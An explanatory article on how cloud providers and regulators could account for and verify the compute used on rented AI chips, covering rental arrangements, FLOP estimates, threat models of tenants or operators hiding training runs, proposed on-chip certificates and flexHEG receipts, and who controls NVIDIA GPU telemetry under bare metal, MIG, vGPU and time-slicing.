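# Hardware-enforced compute accounting and verification in shared cloud AI infrastructure

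## Renting AI chips, and what a provider needs to know

Cloud AI infrastructure consists of data centres full of specialised chips. The company that operates a data centre, called the provider, rents the chips over a network to other companies, called tenants, which run their own work on them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games but also suit the matrix multiplications central to modern AI. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of GPUs. Building such a data centre costs so much upfront that AI developers often rent instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

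A provider knows who its tenants say they are and what they owe, but much less about what they compute, because providers promise not to look at customers' code and data unless a machine needs repair or the law compels them. Governments have taken an interest in what tenants compute. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (cited in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Enforcing such a rule requires some form of compute accounting, which means showing that the workloads a party has declared add up to the full capacity of its chips, leaving no room for undeclared ones. The accounting is hardware-enforced when its evidence comes from the chips and the circuits around them, where the parties cannot easily edit it.

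### Ways to rent a GPU

The simplest arrangement is to rent a whole machine, known as bare metal. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, runs Kubernetes (software that assigns jobs to machines) directly on its servers, with no virtual machines in its customers' clusters. Under a pure bare-metal contract, the tenant manages all the software on the server and the provider controls the network.

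A virtual machine is a simulated server with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical server and keeps them apart, so the provider can divide the hardware among customers and is protected from them. Smaller customers may need only part of a chip, and NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) can split one GPU into as many as seven instances. The largest AI workloads rarely share hardware, and Heim and colleagues assume that they run on machines dedicated to a single customer.

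Finally, a customer can send requests to a model that the provider hosts, without renting a machine. Each request leaves a usage record. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, the record counts the input and output tokens (fragments of words), plus any that the model used for intermediate reasoning. The provider returns the count with the answer, uses it for billing and logs it.

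### The layers between tenant and chip

The top layer is the application, meaning the tenant's code and data, usually built on a standard framework. The server's general-purpose processor runs this code and sends the GPU small programs called kernels, most of which operate on matrices. The driver is the software that carries kernels to the GPU and brings results back. It also usually carries telemetry, the chip's measurements of itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of these measurements, available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation: two utilisation figures, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.

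The hypervisor, if there is one, runs below the driver and the operating system. Firmware, the code stored on a device that starts it up and controls its basic behaviour, is at a lower level still. A separate management controller on the server's main board has its own small processor and network connection. The provider can use it to switch the machine on or off, read its sensors and update firmware, even while the main processor is idle or the tenant's operating system has crashed.

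Some providers add another computer where each server connects to the network. CoreWeave runs its control software on a data processing unit (DPU), a card whose processors work in isolation from the server's own. The card handles routing, firewalls and the separation of tenants' networks, so CoreWeave can enforce its policies without a hypervisor. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds, compares this with the problem Amazon and Microsoft face with their Nitro and Boost systems. It adds that isolation matters even to a customer who rents an entire data centre, because that customer still has to keep interns, consultants and partner companies apart.

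A chip's readings pass through its driver, so whoever runs the driver controls access to them. The tenant runs the driver on bare metal, and normally also in a virtual machine to which the provider has attached a whole GPU. Heim and colleagues therefore rate a GPU's internal utilisation figures and operation counters as difficult to collect on bare metal. The provider can still measure power at the socket and traffic between servers in every arrangement.

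| Form of rental | What the tenant controls | What the provider keeps | What the bill counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Application, driver, operating system | Network, management controller, power supply | Time |
| Virtual machine | Application, guest operating system, usually the GPU driver | The same, plus the hypervisor | Time |
| Fraction of a GPU | Application, sometimes a guest operating system and driver | The same, plus the division of the chip | Time |
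| Hosted model | The requests it sends | Everything else | Tokens |

### Training, inference and the amount of work

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data (the forward pass), the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and an update slightly adjusts every parameter. Inference means using the finished model, and it needs only the forward pass. Developers also run experiments before the main training run, and afterwards they refine the model with further training on smaller datasets.

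The usual unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, typically a multiplication or addition of two numbers. A backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a guide for its customers, puts the two together at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which implies roughly 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about

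6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

while the same model in use spends about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP on each token. The rule is a shortcut. It leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text, and for models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

FLOP measures a quantity of work and FLOP per second measures a speed, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip's peak rate is the highest speed its arithmetic units could reach in theory. It varies with the number format, since chips get through short numbers faster than long ones, and manufacturers also advertise a figure "with sparsity" that is double the one most workloads should use. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, combine these in the formula they would have cloud providers apply to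 each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Providers can supply three of these terms from their own records and the manufacturer's datasheet, provided they know which number format the tenant used. Utilisation is harder to determine. Well-tuned training of large conventional models reaches about 40% of peak in the published reports that CoreWeave cites. Inference generally achieves less, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The figure that most monitoring tools label "GPU utilization" is the fraction of time in which at least one kernel was running, so it can be high while the GPU does very little arithmetic. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, also criticises this metric on energy grounds, because a GPU at "100%" that only moves data draws a fraction of the power of one at "100%"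 that multiplies matrices. A provider who used the monitoring figure as utilisation in the formula could overstate the work many times over.

### What a bill in GPU-hours records

Providers charge for machines by time. According to Lambda's *Billing* page, billing for an on-demand instance starts when the machine launches and passes its health checks, and stops when the customer terminates it, even if nobody uses it. AWS charges a fixed price for each second an instance is in the running state, according to *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. A GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour.

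Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the 16-bit rate of NVIDIA's H100. The provider bills for 720,000 GPU-hours however much the tenant uses the GPUs. The tenant performs about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about 1.3 × 10²³ at 5%, and none if the machines sit idle.

Those GPU-hours do set an upper limit on the tenant's compute. At peak throughput they come to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the tenant cannot have used them to train the 100-billion-parameter model of the earlier example at 16-bit precision, whatever software it used. Such limits let a provider rule out nearly all of its customers as suspects using data it already holds, and Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard for a customer to falsify.

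Where the estimate falls between zero and the ceiling depends on the assumed utilisation and peak rate. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider who cannot measure utilisation use a default value, but any error in that default causes a proportional error in the total. The assumed peak rate matters as much. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they do not state a peak rate. Their figures imply about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. At a peak of 10¹⁵, the same rental would yield 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold it was meant to illustrate.

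Providers of hosted models largely avoid this difficulty. They know the model and the token count, so they can estimate compute by multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens, without guessing utilisation.

### Amount, purpose and belief

A provider or regulator might want to know more than how much compute a tenant used. The total also has to include usage at other providers, because a developer could train a model in stages on several clouds and stay under a reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, since providers can spot a tenant working at the speed of a frontier training run before the total gets large. Avellar and Grunewald think providers would probably need to share information, as banks do to combat fraud.

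The amount of compute a customer uses doesn't show what it was used for. The same number of GPU-hours could go to one big training run, a dozen small ones, or a month of answering customers' queries, and a rule about training runs treats these very differently. Inferring the kind of work from outside signals is called workload classification. A simpler check compares the customer's declared purpose with its line of business, so a small biology laboratory with an enormous compute bill would attract questions. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a well-funded adversary could set up or buy a front company whose business would plausibly explain its compute use.

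In the audit that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the cloud provider collects the logs, does the calculation, adds up the jobs and submits the report. They acknowledge that most of their mechanisms require some trust in the party being audited, which could supply false documents. That may be enough for a regulator dealing with a reputable domestic firm, but not for a rival government or anyone else who trusts neither the tenant nor the provider. One possible remedy is attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying the device and the firmware and software loaded on it, but this helps only those who trust the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that the two sides have no processor they both trust. It covers the checking of declared workloads but treats the search for undeclared computing resources as a separate problem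 outside its scope, so even a perfect account of the declared machines would not reveal any that were left out.

### Who might be hiding what

A threat model specifies who the adversary is and what they can access. Two threat models recur in the research on this subject, and evidence gathered under one does not necessarily apply to the other.

In the tenant model, a customer disguises training as inference or as something unrelated to AI, and the provider tries to detect it. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls the software it runs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The tenant can slow its work down, mix it with other jobs or spread it over several providers, but it cannot rewrite the provider's power readings. These assumptions fit a tenant on a managed or virtual machine better than one on bare metal, who also controls the operating system and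 could interfere with any reading that passes through it.

In the operator model, the company that runs the machines has something to hide, and the verifier is a regulator or another outside party. The operator controls the full software stack and decides what runs where and when, so telemetry proves little unless something protects it. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that stops the operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings, and they present this as the minimum their results need in this setting.

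Other researchers propose methods that don't rely on the chip's own reporting. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that an operator can forge built-in telemetry or replay an old recording of it, so they measure a GPU's power draw with an external probe. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead monitor the electricity supply of a whole facility. The verifier owns the instrument in these schemes, but the operator still chooses the work it observes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trains a monitor on recordings of permitted work and warns that an operator who secretly runs training during the recording can leave the monitor unable to detect later training, with no alarm to reveal the deception.

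The operator model covers a provider who colludes with a tenant, and also an AI developer with its own data centres. Heim and colleagues count the second case as a weakness in their proposal, which relies on the provider as an independent check on the developer. They suggest that when one company is both, regulators may have to fall back on direct inspection, whistleblower schemes, or prudential rules like those for banks.

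## Designs on paper: how an account of compute would add up

### The sum and its least certain term

For the tenant who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and reaches 40% utilisation, the FLOP formula gives

1,000 × 2.592 × 10⁶ s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the provider knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total could be anything from 5.2 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴, a threefold range. Even this range assumes that the provider knows something about the job. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the software uses it.

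Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, based on assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, based on measurement. The measurements could come from counters on the chip that record executed instructions, or from the rate at which data move in and out of its memory. An empirical figure is still only an upper bound for any single job, because it may include operations from other work. A large customer's upper bound is far above any reporting threshold, so the provider has to find out what the customer ran.

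### Balancing available compute against declared work

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean an estimate of how much compute a customer used. Baker and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring declared work to fill the available capacity, and only this stricter accounting can expose hidden work.

The procedure starts with a register of chips, because a verifier must know how many chips there are to judge whether the declared work accounts for all of them. The operator then declares each workload, including the chips it ran on and how long it took. A verifier checks a sample of the declarations, for instance by re-running short stretches of the declared training on machines it trusts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the last step, in which the operator argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours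 are too few to carry out a violation.

How much compute can safely go unexplained depends on the size of the fleet. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s yield about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If a rule forbids undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator could leave almost a third of that compute unexplained without having enough for such a run. With a million chips, the tolerable gap falls to about 3%. It also shrinks over time, because an operator can save a half-trained model and continue training it the next quarter. In the smaller fleet, a 5% gap comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days, which would pass 10²⁶ in about 19 months.

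Utilisation causes trouble here too, because the operator declares an amount of work while the register contains hours. Suppose an operator declares training jobs totalling 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP and claims that they kept 1,000 H100s busy for 30 days at 20% utilisation. If the chips really ran at 60%, the jobs took ten days and the operator had the other twenty free. Baker and colleagues would close this loophole by converting declared work into hours at the highest utilisation the hardware could plausibly reach:

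chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × highest plausible utilisation).

At 60% utilization, the declared work accounts for 240,000 of the 720,000 GPU-hours, and the operator has to explain the other 480,000. But an honest operator whose jobs ran at 20% would have the same 480,000 hours to explain, and even a well-tuned cluster running at 40% would have a third of its hours unexplained. Results from similar workloads and theoretical models of the chips would narrow the plausible range, but Baker and colleagues expect that significant error bars may remain.

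Two proposed alternatives use sensors outside the chip. In the first, a verifier could use power measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare that with the declared total. But training software often computes an intermediate result twice because fetching a stored copy would be slower, so the hardware performs more operations than the model requires. The verifier would therefore need a limit on how much recomputation an operator may claim. In the second, the verifier would accept only those hours in which the pattern of power draw or data traffic fits the declared job.

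An operator can also cheat by padding its declarations. It might declare the same job several times, submit code containing calculations that the chips never carried out, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less compute than running the model would take. A verifier can search for duplicates and demand intermediate results from the declared inference. Baker and colleagues think the calculations that were never carried out would be the hardest of these to catch.

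### Why a negative claim needs every chip

To show that it used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a particular model, a developer needs records from the chips that trained the model. To show that it trained nothing larger, it needs records from every chip it could have used, including idle ones, because any chip missing from the account could have contributed to a hidden run.

Baker and colleagues break the negative claim into parts. The declared workloads must have happened as described and complied with the rules. The known clusters must have run no other large workloads, and there must be no large unknown clusters. The chance of catching a violation is then roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, because a rational cheater will target that check.

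Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden capacity by tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret buildings are hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow. They also doubt that a verifier could safely ignore small sites. Developers are getting better at training one model across several locations, so they could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for a large run. By the formula above, 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so two such sites would together exceed 10²⁶.

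### The provider as verifier

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers. As securers, they protect hardware, networks and customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store high-level data about who used which machines. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and what kind of work they run. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules.

Providers already keep usage records and suspend accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. Existing security measures should stop opportunistic attackers but probably not a state-backed group. Providers could plausibly verify a customer's identity, the broad type of a large workload and the compute it consumed. They would need to see the customer's code and data to confirm which dataset the customer used or whether it ran a required safety test.

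To establish the type of work, the provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. The list should be short, since providers tend to specialise. The provider then runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration, collects readings from the chips and the network, and uses them to set simple thresholds or train a classifier. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out by its tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication between machines and limited internet traffic.

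Any customer who wants one of the listed configurations must then pass an identity check and declare what the machines are for. The provider compares the declaration with the classifier's result and investigates further where the classifier's confidence is low. The follow-up matters because, as Heim and colleagues warn, even a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

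Network records help determine which machines' compute should be added together. If two servers have no connection capable of carrying training traffic, they probably did not work on the same training run, however many GPU-hours the customer bought in total. A provider can check this from the layout of its own network without inspecting any code.

The whole procedure depends on the provider's honesty, and a tenant who disputes the readings has no independent evidence.

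### Meters for ordinary clouds

Well before governments took an interest in training runs, computer scientists were looking for a meter that both cloud providers and customers could trust, starting with the customer's bill. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services*, Sekar and Maniatis (2011) argued that customers should be able to check that their programs physically consumed the resources on the bill and that this consumption was justified under an agreed policy.

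*Towards Verifiable Resource Accounting for Outsourced Computation* (Chen, Maniatis and colleagues, 2013) describes ALIBI, a first version of a system for verifiable resource accounting. A small trusted monitor ran underneath the provider's software and tracked the processor cycles and memory that each customer's virtual machine received. Customers had to trust the monitor, but no longer had to take the provider's word for the bill.

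*AccTEE* (Goltzsche et al., 2019) moved the meter into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter unnoticed. It automatically inserted code into programs in WebAssembly, a portable format, to count instructions as they ran. The program and its data stayed confidential, and the customer and provider could both rely on the count without trusting each other, though both had to trust the processor's manufacturer.

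These methods do not carry over directly to GPUs. A monitor underneath the hypervisor can track CPU use because it can detect which virtual machine is running. But once a provider has attached a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the tenant's driver sends kernels straight to the chip, and the monitor can record only that the tenant has the GPU, which the bill already shows. AccTEE counts the instructions a program runs on the CPU, but nearly all the arithmetic in AI takes place in GPU kernels. Counting GPU instructions would not be enough, because one instruction may multiply two numbers while another multiplies two small matrices.

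The incentives also differ, since a customer checking a bill worries about overcounting, while a tenant hiding a training run wants its compute to be undercounted.

### Certificates signed by the AI chip

Baker and colleagues outline a meter inside the AI chip, which they call hardware-backed workload certificates. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and system software. The chip's manufacturer normally approves this code, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier.

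A user who loads a job would have to state whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model and the data will be. The approved software would check this statement against the code and data in use, and sign a certificate with a key that the user cannot read. It would have to monitor activity inside the cluster as well as the outputs, because a user could encode a forbidden model in output that looks harmless.

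A user who submits genuine certificates could still run another job and delete its certificate. One remedy is for the chip to keep a running count of certificates in storage that the user cannot rewrite. Another is to record each job's GPU-hours on its certificate, so that a missing certificate leaves a gap in the total. A stricter chip would limit its own functions unless it regularly received confirmation that its certificates had arrived. Users might also connect approved chips to altered ones that log nothing, so each chip would have to check that the others in its cluster run the same software.

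This design is one way to address the problem of secrecy, because the software examines the tenant's code and data on the chip where they are in use, and only the certificate needs to leave. Baker and colleagues also consider network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips. These work less well because a tenant can encrypt its traffic, which makes the copied data useless to a verifier without access to the key.

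Recognising what the chip is doing remains unsolved. Tenants write their own code, and Baker and colleagues do not yet have a reliable way for the software to find a model's parameters and training data when a tenant disguises them.

### Receipts from a second processor

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the meter in a separate processor next to the AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that detects tampering. They call the combination a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG. The separate processor, called the guarantee processor, can be small and simple, with a published design that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders would find it difficult to inspect a GPU's design, which is a trade secret.

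The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and issues signed receipts for the work it observes. One receipt might record that a device contributed a certain number of FLOP to an intermediate result. Receipts from many devices combine into a total, and the final receipt can show that training a model took less compute than some limit without revealing the exact figure. The processor can also confirm that a chip was idle, which is necessary for claims that something did not happen.

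Adding up the receipts is hard because chips in a cluster pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 3 units of work and sends the result to chip B, which performs 2 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only running totals, B would return a total of 5. A would add this to its own 3 and get 8 instead of the correct total of 5, because it counted its own work twice.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by having the devices exchange lists. Each device starts with an empty memory, a new identifier and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data, it attaches a list of every device whose work could have influenced that data, with a FLOP count for each. The receiving device merges that list with its own and keeps the higher count for any device on both. In the example, A ends up with 3 for itself and 2 for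 B, which gives the correct total of 5. For a cluster of a million devices, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

Data from outside the cluster can still make the total too low. A tenant could disguise a partly trained model as training data, so that the FLOP already used to train it would go uncounted. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. They suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and vouch for it. Alternatively, the devices could block unexplained data until a long delay had passed. They estimate that if every run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

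The method also assumes that each device already has a correct count for its own chip, since merging the counts does not correct errors in them. Petrie and Aarne say the count could come from the chip's performance counters, from scanning the kernels it runs, or from an estimate based on power. Using performance counters works only if the GPU's reports can be trusted, and estimating from power brings back the uncertainty about utilisation.

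Whoever can approve changes to the guarantee processor's firmware controls the processor. Petrie and colleagues don't settle who that should be, and their options range from the chip's owner to a group of states. If a cloud provider alone could approve changes, its tenants and foreign governments would again have to trust the provider.

### A run split across providers

Heim and colleagues expect AI developers to try something like structuring, in which bank customers break a large transfer into small ones to avoid automatic reports. In their example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 60,000 H100s for 90 days. If a tenant moves the run through four providers in turn, spending 22.5 days with each, no provider records more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate of computation would still reveal the run to all four.

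A tenant willing to wait could also keep the rate down by renting 15,000 chips for 90 days from each of the four providers in turn. The total and the rate at each provider would then be a quarter of the original figures, but training would take a year instead of three months. Renting from all four at once would avoid the wait, but the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run, and providers meter traffic into and out of their clusters.

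If a developer trains a model slowly, moving it from one provider to the next, no single provider's records look unusual. FlexHEG devices could transfer the FLOP count along with the half-trained model, but the count would be interrupted at any provider without them. If the developer then returned the model to a flexHEG cluster as outside data, the only safeguard would be the audit or the delay. Without such devices, providers would have to share their customer records and identify who owns each customer.

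Developers could also train several smaller models separately and combine them afterwards. The devices would record these as unrelated runs, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect the combination to perform worse than a single large model, so they suggest setting limits low enough to account for this.

### The missing hardware

Workload certificates and flexHEG receipts both need a count that the user cannot falsify, and proof that the approved monitoring software stayed in place for as long as the chip was running. An attestation report made at start-up does not prove this, because the user might replace the software later. For future designs, Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or surprise queries that must be answered quickly.

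The certificates depend on secure boot, which has often failed. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone with access to the machine replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check passes. Baker and colleagues cite failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA, and security specialists told them that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

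New hardware would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. But they estimate that if manufacturers build the parts into the AI chips themselves, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published, the switch would not be complete until the end of 2028 at the earliest. Adding a separate device to existing servers would be faster. For this they prefer the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which other manufacturers can replace.

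A provider that only wants to meter its tenants mainly needs a counter that their software cannot reach. It has less need for enclosures and tamper sensors, which protect against people with physical access to a machine, because cloud tenants normally have no such access. Petrie and Aarne think that monitoring software backed by TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to break it would be hard to hide. If the verifier suspects the provider, physical protection becomes essential because the provider's staff can open the servers.

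## Technical documentation: dedicated and shared GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs already measure how busy their parts are. Whether a tenant's software can interfere with those measurements depends on how the provider rents out the GPU. Providers commonly do this in six ways, from giving one tenant a whole machine to having many programs take turns on a single GPU. Most public knowledge of these arrangements comes from NVIDIA's manuals, which describe how the hardware is supposed to behave.

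### Whole GPUs

On a bare-metal machine, one tenant has every GPU in the server, including all the compute units, cache and memory, and shares only the data centre's network and power supply with other tenants. The tenant also runs the GPU driver with administrator rights.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone with such rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a GPU, and that even the H100 has no sealed log to preserve the original values. NVIDIA's own instructions support the part about suppression. *Profiling*, a page of the manual for its monitoring tool DCGM, gives a one-line command that pauses the collection of detailed activity figures for the whole machine so that other developer tools can use the same counters. While collection is paused, DCGM returns blank values, whereas forged values would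 leave no gap. A provider would notice the blanks but couldn't tell whether a tenant was debugging or hiding something.

That leaves the provider with the management controller's sensors, the traffic through its network switches and the power feed, none of which directly measures how many arithmetic operations the GPUs perform. However, a provider keeps control of the driver, even without a hypervisor, if it manages the operating system itself and only lets tenants run containers (packages of software that share the host's operating system) without administrator rights.

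With pass-through, the hypervisor attaches a whole GPU to a tenant's virtual machine. The GPU's compute units, cache and memory still belong to one tenant, though tenants with different GPUs in the same server share its power supplies and main board. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, only software inside the virtual machine can monitor a passed-through GPU, and NVIDIA's command-line tool does not list the GPU when run from the hypervisor. The provider therefore has no more access to the GPU's own counters than on bare metal, even though it runs the hypervisor. Large AI workloads run on whole GPUs, so the provider has the least visibility into the workloads that use the most compute.

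### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG lets a provider divide one GPU among several tenants who use it at the same time. A GPU's compute units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), normally all share one large L2 cache, which they reach through an on-chip switch called the crossbar. The cache connects to the GPU's memory through memory controllers and channels.

NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a page of the MIG manual, describes how the feature cuts these parts into slices. A memory slice is an eighth of the memory, together with the matching controllers and cache. A compute slice is a seventh of the SMs available in MIG mode. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes, that makes eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes and seven compute slices of 14 SMs. The provider combines slices into instances, but only in certain sizes:

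| Instance on a 40 GB A100 | SMs | Share of memory and L2 cache | Most that fit on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 14 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 2g.10gb | 28 | 2/8 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 42 | 4/8 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 56 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 7g.40gb | 98 | All | 1 |

Every instance needs at least one compute slice, so a GPU can hold no more than seven instances. This limit has stayed the same across several generations, and NVIDIA lists seven instances of 23 gigabytes each for the Blackwell GPUs in its GB200 system.

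Some capacity is wasted because the compute and memory slices don't match. Two 3g.20gb instances, for example, use all the memory and leave one compute slice unusable. MIG also uses only 98 of the A100's 108 SMs, so enabling it lowers the chip's peak arithmetic throughput by about 9%. A provider that calculates a tenant's maximum compute from the datasheet should account for this reduction.

NVIDIA gives each instance its own crossbar ports, sections of L2 cache, memory controllers and memory address lines, so one tenant's work should not push another's data out of the cache or take its bandwidth. The tenants still share the GPU's firmware, its power supply and its connection to the rest of the server. The separation is also incomplete in practice. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a way to detect activity in a neighbouring instance by timing memory operations.

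An instance can be divided further into "compute instances", which have their own SMs but share memory and cache. They are better suited to separating one tenant's jobs than to separating tenants who distrust each other.

NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and a second version with the H100 in 2022. The second version divides the chip in much the same way. According to Gu and colleagues, its main addition is hardware support for confidential computing, which lets a protected area cover a single instance. Previously, a protected area had to cover at least one whole GPU. When they wrote, NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for combining MIG with confidential computing. NVIDIA also advertises dedicated video decoders for each instance on Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, whereas the smallest standard instance on the A100 has none.

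A provider that offers MIG instances normally keeps the driver on the host. Creating or resizing an instance requires administrator rights, which tenants don't need to run their work. A tenant that rents the whole machine and divides the GPUs itself controls both the division and the counters.

### Virtual GPUs that take turns

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, can also let tenants share a chip by taking turns on the same SMs, cache and memory channels. Each virtual machine gets what looks like its own GPU, with a fixed block of memory that stays reserved until the provider removes the virtual GPU. NVIDIA's *vGPU Features* gives a default switching rate of 480 times a second for up to seven virtual GPUs and 960 for eight or more, so a turn lasts about one or two milliseconds. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes the memory and fault isolation as strong, but recommends MIG for tenants who need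 predictable performance. A provider can also combine the two by running each virtual GPU on a MIG instance.

In this arrangement, the tenant installs a driver in its virtual machine, and the provider runs NVIDIA's vGPU manager in the hypervisor underneath. From the hypervisor, the provider can read each tenant's use of the compute engine and memory bandwidth every second. It can also list the programs running inside the virtual machine by name, with each one's share of the GPU, although a tenant could give a training program a harmless name.

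The tenant sees less than the provider. Inside the virtual machine, power draw, temperature and clock speeds read as zero or "not applicable". The provider gets the most detail when a virtual GPU has a MIG instance's entire memory to itself. NVIDIA's tool, run from the hypervisor, then reports SM activity, matrix arithmetic and the use of different number formats.

These readings can be wrong even when no one has tampered with them. NVIDIA acknowledges that a fault in versions 19.0 to 19.4 of the software made virtual GPUs on Windows hypervisors appear 0% busy while tenants were using them. In a separate list of known problems, NVIDIA reports that its tools showed idle A100s as 100% busy.

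### Shared without partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on one GPU at once without dividing the chip. Since the Volta generation, each program has had its own address space, so it cannot read or overwrite another's memory through ordinary instructions. An administrator can cap the percentage of the SMs' threads that each program may use. But the programs share the cache, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware, and an error in one can crash the others. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommends the service only for cooperating processes that effectively form a single application, which excludes most pairs of cloud tenants. A newer option adds memory partitions to MPS, though NVIDIA notes that these do not strictly isolate memory or performance.

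Plain time-slicing between containers offers the least separation. The administrator tells Kubernetes to treat one GPU as several "replicas" and gives each container a replica. The containers take turns on the chip. Unlike a virtual GPU, a replica has no reserved memory, so one container can fill the memory that another needs. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas have no memory or fault isolation. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning and suggests the method for work that leaves the GPU idle much of the time.

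In both arrangements, a single driver on the host serves every program. If the provider runs the host, it controls that driver. But often one tenant runs the host and shares the GPUs among its own teams, and the provider sees only a rented machine.

### Who controls the readings

| Arrangement | What each tenant has to itself | Who controls the driver and counters | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|---|
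| Bare metal | The whole machine | Tenant | Management controller, network traffic, power feed |
| Whole GPU passed through | The whole GPU | Tenant | The same, plus the virtual machine's use of the main processor |
| MIG instance | SMs, L2 cache, memory, memory channels | Provider, on the host | Activity of each instance, power of the whole GPU |
| Virtual GPU taking turns | A reserved block of memory | Provider in the hypervisor; tenant in its own virtual machine | Each tenant's and program's share of the GPU, power of the whole GPU |
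| MPS | An address space | Whoever runs the host | Figures for the whole GPU, if the provider runs the host |
| Time-slicing between containers | Turns on the GPU, with no reserved memory | Whoever runs the host | Figures for the whole GPU, if the provider runs the host |

In every row, NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware, so even a provider that controls the driver relies on NVIDIA for accurate counts. An outside verifier has to trust both the provider and NVIDIA.

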